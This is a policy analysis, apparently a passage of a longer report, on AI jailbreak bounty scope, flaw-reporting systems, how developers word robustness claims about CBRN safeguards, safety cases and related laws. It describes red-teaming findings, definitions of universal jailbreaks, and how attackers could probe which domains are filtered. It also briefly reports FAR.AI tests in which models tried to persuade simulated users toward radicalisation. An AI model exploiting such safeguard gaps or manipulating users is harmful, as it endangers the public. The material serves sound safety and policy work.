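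After Amazon's June 2026 report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported method, which it considered minor. People outside Anthropic disagreed sharply about how serious the finding was. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials about it on a Thursday night, and that at least five other companies also called the administration. By Friday night, users had lost access to the model. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

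Moussouris's view supports Anthropic's technical judgement, although Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. The government source, however, was complaining about how Anthropic responded. Even if the weakness was minor, Anthropic could still have been too slow to explain why.

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a shared scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic would score each one on four questions:

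- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other answers. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored zero, since Anthropic reported that weaker models could match it. Reviewers can raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

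The scale could help a developer and a government discuss a finding before either takes drastic action. It might not have settled this dispute, because the two sides would still have had to agree on what existing tools could do. It also covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic has proposed no public equivalent for chemistry jailbreaks.

A developer can also respond to an out-of-scope finding without building a new classifier. FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users on subjects such as radicalisation and incitement, and many did without a jailbreak. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer versions of their models made far fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* credits the disclosure with fixes at OpenAI and Google. Some of the improvement might have happened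 anyway, since the companies were releasing new versions at the time.

### Testers look where the scope points

Scope rules affect which weaknesses people find, because professional testers need to be paid and assigned testers work on the questions they are given. Anthropic set its top reward for Opus 4 at $26,000 and estimated that a skilled tester would need about 50 hours to earn it, or $520 an hour. The reward rose with the quality and breadth of the jailbreak. Someone who spent the same 50 hours on an excluded subject could expect only publicity.

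An invented example shows how this can distort the results. Suppose testers spend 900 hours on biology, where they find one serious jailbreak every 300 hours on average. They spend only ten hours on chemistry, where they find one every 20 hours. The expected numbers of findings are

900 / 300 = 3 in biology and 10 / 20 = 0.5 in chemistry.

The programme can expect six times as many findings in biology as in chemistry, even though chemistry is 15 times easier to break. If findings occur independently, the chance of finding nothing in chemistry is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A manager who counted reports would probably conclude that biology was the weaker domain. A developer has to record the hours spent on each domain, as well as the number of findings, to avoid this mistake. FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids it by running the same attacks in every domain.

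The distortion also affects Anthropic's case for its safeguards. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would discover a highly effective universal jailbreak long before bounty hunters, red-teamers or people who post jailbreaks publicly did. That is plausible where Anthropic pays many skilled people to look, but in a domain where nobody is paid, an attacker has less competition and is more likely to find a jailbreak first.

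Vendors' policies may also focus on different problems from the ones people encounter. Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and with academic research. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the public incidents involved harmful or unsafe content. Incident databases depend on what journalists and users notice, so they don't measure how common each problem is. But they suggest that a programme limited to technical flaws will miss much of what troubles the public.

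### Narrow bounties or reports of any flaw?

A narrow bounty is much easier to run because the company can tell testers in advance which findings count, prepare scoring guides and hire reviewers who know the subject. Anthropic made its 2025 programme invite-only so it could respond to submissions promptly.

Expert review takes time even under favourable conditions. If a specialist had spent two hours on each of the 179 ChatGPT agent submissions, the review would have taken 358 hours, or about 22 hours for each submission above the risk threshold. The submitters had relevant doctorates and used OpenAI's own scoring guides. A public invitation to report anything would probably produce a lower share of serious findings, and reviewers might take longer to find each one.

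Safety is another reason to keep a bounty narrow. To prove that a weapons jailbreak works, a tester usually has to produce dangerous answers and send them to someone. Each domain a developer adds to the bounty produces more of this material and exposes more people to it. For child sexual abuse material, even possessing the evidence may be illegal. A developer with no chemical classifier to test may reasonably decide not to pay strangers to generate chemical-weapons instructions.

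One reason to accept reports of any flaw is that researchers may not know where to send them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed or which applied to a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could affect several companies' models.

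Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a common reporting form that accepts every kind of flaw, repeating a position from a 2025 paper. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that could lead to a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. With such a form, a company whose bounty covered only biology could not reject a chemical jailbreak at the first step for being out of scope.

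The form sorts reports after they arrive, based on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and stops the normal submission. Otherwise, the person has to complete only six fields and can add more detail, then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

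This would have suited FAR.AI's general method, which might have worked on other companies' models too. But sending a working jailbreak to many organisations creates more copies that someone could leak or steal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and their system doesn't store reports by default, but the recipients would still store them. For a weapons jailbreak, it would be safer to send most recipients a short warning and give the full details only to the affected developers.

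The two approaches are compatible, because a company can accept reports of any flaw while paying for only a few kinds. Anthropic already does something like this by excluding jailbreaks from its public bounty but asking people to report them by email. There is no public account of the results. Without describing any attacks, a developer could publish how many out-of-scope reports it received in each domain and how many of the reported flaws it fixed, judged acceptable or left open.

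Accepting more reports would only partly correct the bias in what people find. A form helps someone who has already discovered a chemical jailbreak, but it offers no payment for spending 50 hours looking for one. To learn how weak its safeguards are in an excluded domain, a developer has to commission some tests there, even if it offers no public reward. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

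## How should a public robustness claim state its limits?

FAR.AI's researchers missed the footnote about biology when they announced their chemical jailbreak of Claude Opus 4. They study such documents for a living, so journalists, customers and officials are at least as likely to miss a limit that appears far from the claim it qualifies. Developers can prevent much of this confusion by stating the main limits in the claim itself. Of four claims that leading companies made in 2025, only OpenAI's came close.

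### What four companies claimed in 2025

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" Opus 4's CBRN-related capabilities. The footnote about biology was three pages earlier. Other limits were in a separate safeguards report, where Anthropic explained what it meant by "robust" and acknowledged weaker protection against kinds of CBRN weapon it had not focused on. An appendix to that report lists seven criteria for the safeguards. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for two of them, threat modelling and protection on other companies' platforms, although its broad claim depended on both.

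In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI limited its claim by saying that, with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Both pathways in the threat model are biological, so a careful reader can infer that the claim doesn't cover chemical weapons, even though the section's title refers to safeguards for "High Biological and Chemical Risk".

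The reader can't work out much more than that, because OpenAI published only an outline of the threat model. It mapped the steps of an attack with a respiratory virus, for example, but did not say how far the map applies to bacteria or toxins. The word "cannot" is also too strong. Later in the same card, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after launch and argues only that it has made this risk small enough, so "are very unlikely to" would have matched its evidence better.

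Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence of robustness but not a complete argument that their models were safe. He was much more critical of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind.

In August 2025, xAI said it had "deployed filters" for abuse related to biological and chemical weapons, without explaining what the filters were or how well they worked. It also said that even without the filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests normally and 1% with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct requests about making sarin, but he added that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow. Because xAI had not published what its safeguards were meant to cover, nobody outside the company could tell whether those answers were a failure of the safeguards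 or outside their scope.

Google DeepMind said its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model might have dangerous CBRN capabilities. According to Stein-Perlman, the company used classifiers, but its report on the model gave almost no information about safeguards and did not even specify that the classifiers blocked harmful answers. He suspected the company mostly meant biology by "CBRN". A few months earlier, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind had said it aimed to justify releasing models with structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk of misuse was tolerably low. The report, as Stein-Perlman describes it, falls well short of that aim.

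Outsiders learned more about both companies' filters from the block rates that FAR.AI measured in July 2026. But FAR.AI tested newer models, so the rates can't show what the filters covered in 2025.

### A checklist for a complete claim

A test result applies to one system under one procedure. A working group on biological evaluations at NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards as part of the system. The procedure includes the tasks, the testers' access and resources, the scoring and the baseline. Changing any of these can change the result, so a claim that leaves them out is hard to interpret.

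The table lists eight things a complete robustness claim should state, and where the Anthropic and OpenAI documents stood on each.

| What to state | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard domain and type of content | CBRN in the claim; biology-only classifiers in a footnote | Two biological pathways; three main classes of content |
| Attacker | People with basic scientific training | Novices and experts |
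| Length of interaction | Dozens of questions over weeks or months | Persistent use over weeks or months |
| Attacks and effort tested | Hours published for earlier classifiers, but not for human attacks on the biology ones | 40 hours by FAR.AI; no hours for the 16 specialists |
| What counts as a successful attack | Detailed answers to most questions in a domain | Scores above an unpublished threshold |
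| Version and date | Several versions, up to May 2025 | Several versions, up to July 2025 |
| Whether the tested system is the deployed one | No for the public challenge; near-final versions for the automated tests | Mostly early versions, which OpenAI then patched |
| Known exclusions | Weaker protection against short interactions and other CBRN weapons | Disputed dual-use content and combinations of harmless answers; nothing specific on chemical weapons |

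Both companies published most of this information somewhere. They mainly left out how much human effort went into attacking the biology safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, what score counted as dangerous.

A developer that offers one model in several products needs to answer these questions for each product. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for every major form of access, because protection may differ between platforms. It also recommends reporting results by category of biological risk, along with the false positive rate. Any robustness claim should include that rate, because a filter that blocked every question would be very robust but useless.

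Pre-release testers can help with the seventh row. SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the ones the public will get, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to find out what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

Developers can already use *STREAM*, a standard for reporting benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts. But these benchmarks don't measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, and GovAI finds no agreed way to judge that.

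FAR.AI's technical report on its leaderboard nearly completes the checklist. Timm and colleagues name each model, the week they tested it and how much reasoning they allowed it to do. They list what they left out, such as adaptive attacks, and disclose that they capped the length of some models' answers, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of them.

The announcement was less precise than the technical report. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks was universal in biology. A jailbreak can draw out some biological information without being universal, so the announcement's claim may be literally true. But many readers would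 conclude that Grok's safeguards were as weak in biology as in the other domains.

### Seven meanings of "universal"

"We found no universal jailbreak" is probably the most common robustness claim, and its meaning depends on who makes it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest definition. The paper illustrates in detail how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough.

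| Tester or author | What a universal jailbreak has to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty test | Get detailed answers to all ten questions |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Get passing answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Anthropic, safeguards report, May 2025 | Get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent bounty, July 2025 | Complete a series of biological steps with one strategy |
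| UK AI Security Institute, trends report, December 2025 | Work across a range of categories of harmful request |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Work on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |
| Clymer and colleagues | Turn any question into one that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give, with almost no human effort |

Suppose a jailbreak gets detailed answers to 80% of the questions in every test. It would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition and Anthropic's May 2025 definition, but not under Clymer and colleagues' definition or in either of Anthropic's earlier tests. Depending on the definition, a developer could truthfully report either "no universal jailbreak" or "one universal jailbreak" for the same attack.

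A strict definition of a "universal" attack weakens a developer's claim to have found none, because fewer attacks can meet it. The developer can avoid this problem by also reporting how many questions the best attack answered and how long it took to develop. A statement such as "The best attack answered six of eight questions after 40 hours" is informative however the reader defines "universal".

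### Rewriting an overbroad claim

The checklist can make Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 checkable. The table goes through the claim phrase by phrase, using only facts that Anthropic had published by May 2025.

| Original wording | What it leaves open | More precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| "the measures we have implemented" | Which safeguards apply to which weapons | Real-time classifiers for biological weapons, with refusal training and monitoring for all CBRN weapons |
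| "make us robust" | How often the safeguards may fail | Make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, though some will still appear |
| "to persistent attempts" | Who is trying, and for how long | By people with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months |
| "to misuse" | What kind of help counts | To get detailed guidance, as opposed to single well-known facts |
| the model's "CBRN-related capabilities" | Which weapons | On the biological weapons that the classifiers cover |

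With the test results and exclusions added, the full claim might read:

> Claude Opus 4 has classifiers that block detailed help with certain biological weapons. They make it much harder for people with basic scientific training to get the dozens of answers they would need over weeks or months. Before release, near-final classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 known attacks on 25 biology questions. Human testers found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic has effective fixes for them. Anthropic expects highly effective jailbreaks to be publicly available on up to 10–20% of days. No classifier is designed for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For those, Anthropic relies on refusal training and monitoring. Protection is also weaker against attackers who need only a little help, and some vetted customers use the model without the classifiers.

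This version still lacks the number of hours people spent attacking the biology classifiers, a figure Anthropic did not publish. It should also have excluded the contractor chats where the classifiers were not running.

The rewritten claim is much longer than the original, and a company will want a shorter one for a headline. It could write, "New filters make it much harder to get sustained help with biological weapons from Claude Opus 4; they do not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons." This leaves out most of the checklist but keeps the limit that FAR.AI missed.

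A little evidence suggests that people understand a safety score better than its limits. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, asked 21 people to explore a website that rates AI models for risk. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The result is still a reason to state exclusions next to the main claim instead of expecting readers to look for them.

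### What a safety case adds

Even a precise robustness claim may not show that a model is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process for making that case. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally including the attackers it expects and the assumptions it makes. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to keep testing them after release. Finally, it explains why the safeguards, evidence and testing plan are sufficient. The institute wants outside experts to gather or assess some of the evidence and to criticise the final argument. It also sees value in publishing a version, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

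A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, in which each claim rests on narrower claims that people can test. Clymer and colleagues start from the claim that an AI assistant does not raise a class of risk above a chosen threshold. Three supporting claims have to hold:

- the assistant can add to that class of risk only by helping novices along one named pathway;
- the safeguards keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold;
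- the developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the model is available.

Developers of narrow safeguards usually don't show that the pathways they leave out add little risk. If a developer claims robustness against CBRN weapons but safeguards only the biological pathway, it has to show that the model can't add meaningfully to chemical, radiological or nuclear risk. Anthropic argued along these lines when it said its assumptions probably captured the bulk of the risk, but it kept the supporting analysis private. OpenAI's claim applies only to its named pathways, so it gives no assurance about any others. Either company could have limited its top-level claim to biological weapons, which would have needed much less support.

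To test the second claim, specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered over time. Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds to their total time the time a separate team needed to get around a ban.

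The developer then estimates how many attackers would put up with the delay. Suppose that 100 novices a year seriously attempt an attack. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. An unguarded model raises each person's chance to 1%, and the total to one a year. Now suppose the safeguards take so long to defeat that 70 people give up on the model and continue without it. The expected number becomes

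30 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.001 = 0.37.

The model has added 0.27 successful attacks a year, which would pass a threshold of 0.3.

That result assumes the 70 have no other means of attack. If the same model has weak safeguards in chemistry, and all 70 switch to a chemical attack with a 1% chance of success, the total goes back to one a year and the model has added 0.9. The biology test is unchanged, but the claim about CBRN risk as a whole fails. A threshold based on deaths would give the chemical attacks less weight, but the developer would still have to count them.

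The method also requires that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than the deployed ones, a condition Anthropic's chemistry challenge did not clearly meet. The red-teamers must be more capable on average than the novices they stand in for. The developer must also estimate how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and be able to correct the problem in time. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example.

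The numbers are the weakest part, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist, so the developer has to survey experts. Anthropic avoided a numerical target for Opus 4 partly because of this lack of data. It is a fair objection to presenting 0.27 as a measurement, but a weaker one to the argument's structure, because a developer could state the same supporting claims in words and readers would still see which ones lacked evidence.

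### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates some of these statements. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

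California's legal definition of catastrophic risk matters for claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model can contribute by, for example, giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The law therefore treats the four kinds of weapon alike, and 50 casualties is well within the range of a chemical attack. A California State Assembly analysis notes one exclusion, for information already public in a substantially similar form.

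Anthropic made its claim about Opus 4 before the law took effect. If a developer made a similar claim now, a court might have to decide whether a footnote kept the main text from being misleading. The developer could cite the footnote, its refusal training in the other domains, and the good-faith exemption. The developer would have a much easier case if the main text had named biology.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Those two requirements leave most of the checklist to the developer's discretion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state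 to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, an earlier version banned knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The legislature replaced that text in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the new ban in terms close to California's and doesn't mention omissions. A statement can still mislead by leaving something out, so the change may make little difference to a claim like Anthropic's. It could matter more for a company that says almost nothing about its safeguards.

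European rules focus on what companies tell regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce systemic risks. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and to publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code groups all CBRN weapons in one risk category, so a developer that follows its headings could publish a claim that hides differences between biology and chemistry.

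A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that penalties for misleading statements encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. The concern is reasonable because a vague statement such as "we have deployed filters" is hard to prove false. Required reports limit how much a company can leave out, but only if the rules specify what the reports must contain. Legally requiring companies to complete something like the checklist would reduce what they gain by being vague.

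### Would publishing the boundaries help attackers?

The main argument against precise claims is that attackers can read them too. A would-be poisoner who reads that a model has no chemical classifier learns where to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biological testing may draw attention to ways of misusing AI. A broad claim of robustness might even deter some amateurs who would have succeeded.

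An attacker can find out which domains have filters by asking a few questions, especially if the product shows a notice when it blocks a request or switches models. If each openly harmful question had a 10% chance of getting the account banned, asking one in each of five domains would carry a 41% chance of a ban (1 − 0.9⁵). An attacker with a published list of filtered domains could avoid that risk. But a ban does little to stop someone who can open another account, and FAR.AI has already published block rates by domain for four companies' models.

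Customers and governments have more to lose from secrecy. A school or a chemical supplier that relies on a broad claim may not add its own protections, and officials may test in the wrong place. Bluffing also stops working as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak, as FAR.AI did within days of the Opus 4 launch.

The case for publishing finer details is weaker, because they would help someone plan an attack and most members of the public don't need them to understand a claim. An attacker would otherwise have to do a lot of work to learn which steps in making a weapon a developer considers critical, which organisms its filter covers or what score triggers a block. A developer can therefore publish the domains, the kind of attacker, the test results and the main exclusions, and give the threat model, test questions and working jailbreaks only to people who can check them safely.

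Some organisations already work this way. OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute read its policy text and its monitors' reasoning. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report but offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. California's law also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

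Private access is useful only if testers can report their conclusions through a reliable channel. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the concerns about Fable 5's safeguards reached the US government informally, and officials improvised their response. Testers also need to be able to tell the public whether a developer's claim matches the evidence they saw. If the developer can veto that statement, readers still have to rely on the developer's word alone.

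If a developer discovers a serious weakness that it can't fix quickly, it can reasonably delay publishing the details, as software companies do with security flaws. In the meantime, it can limit its public claim to the domains it has good evidence for, without describing how weak the others are. Attackers may guess that the missing domains are easier targets, but they would still have to find a jailbreak.
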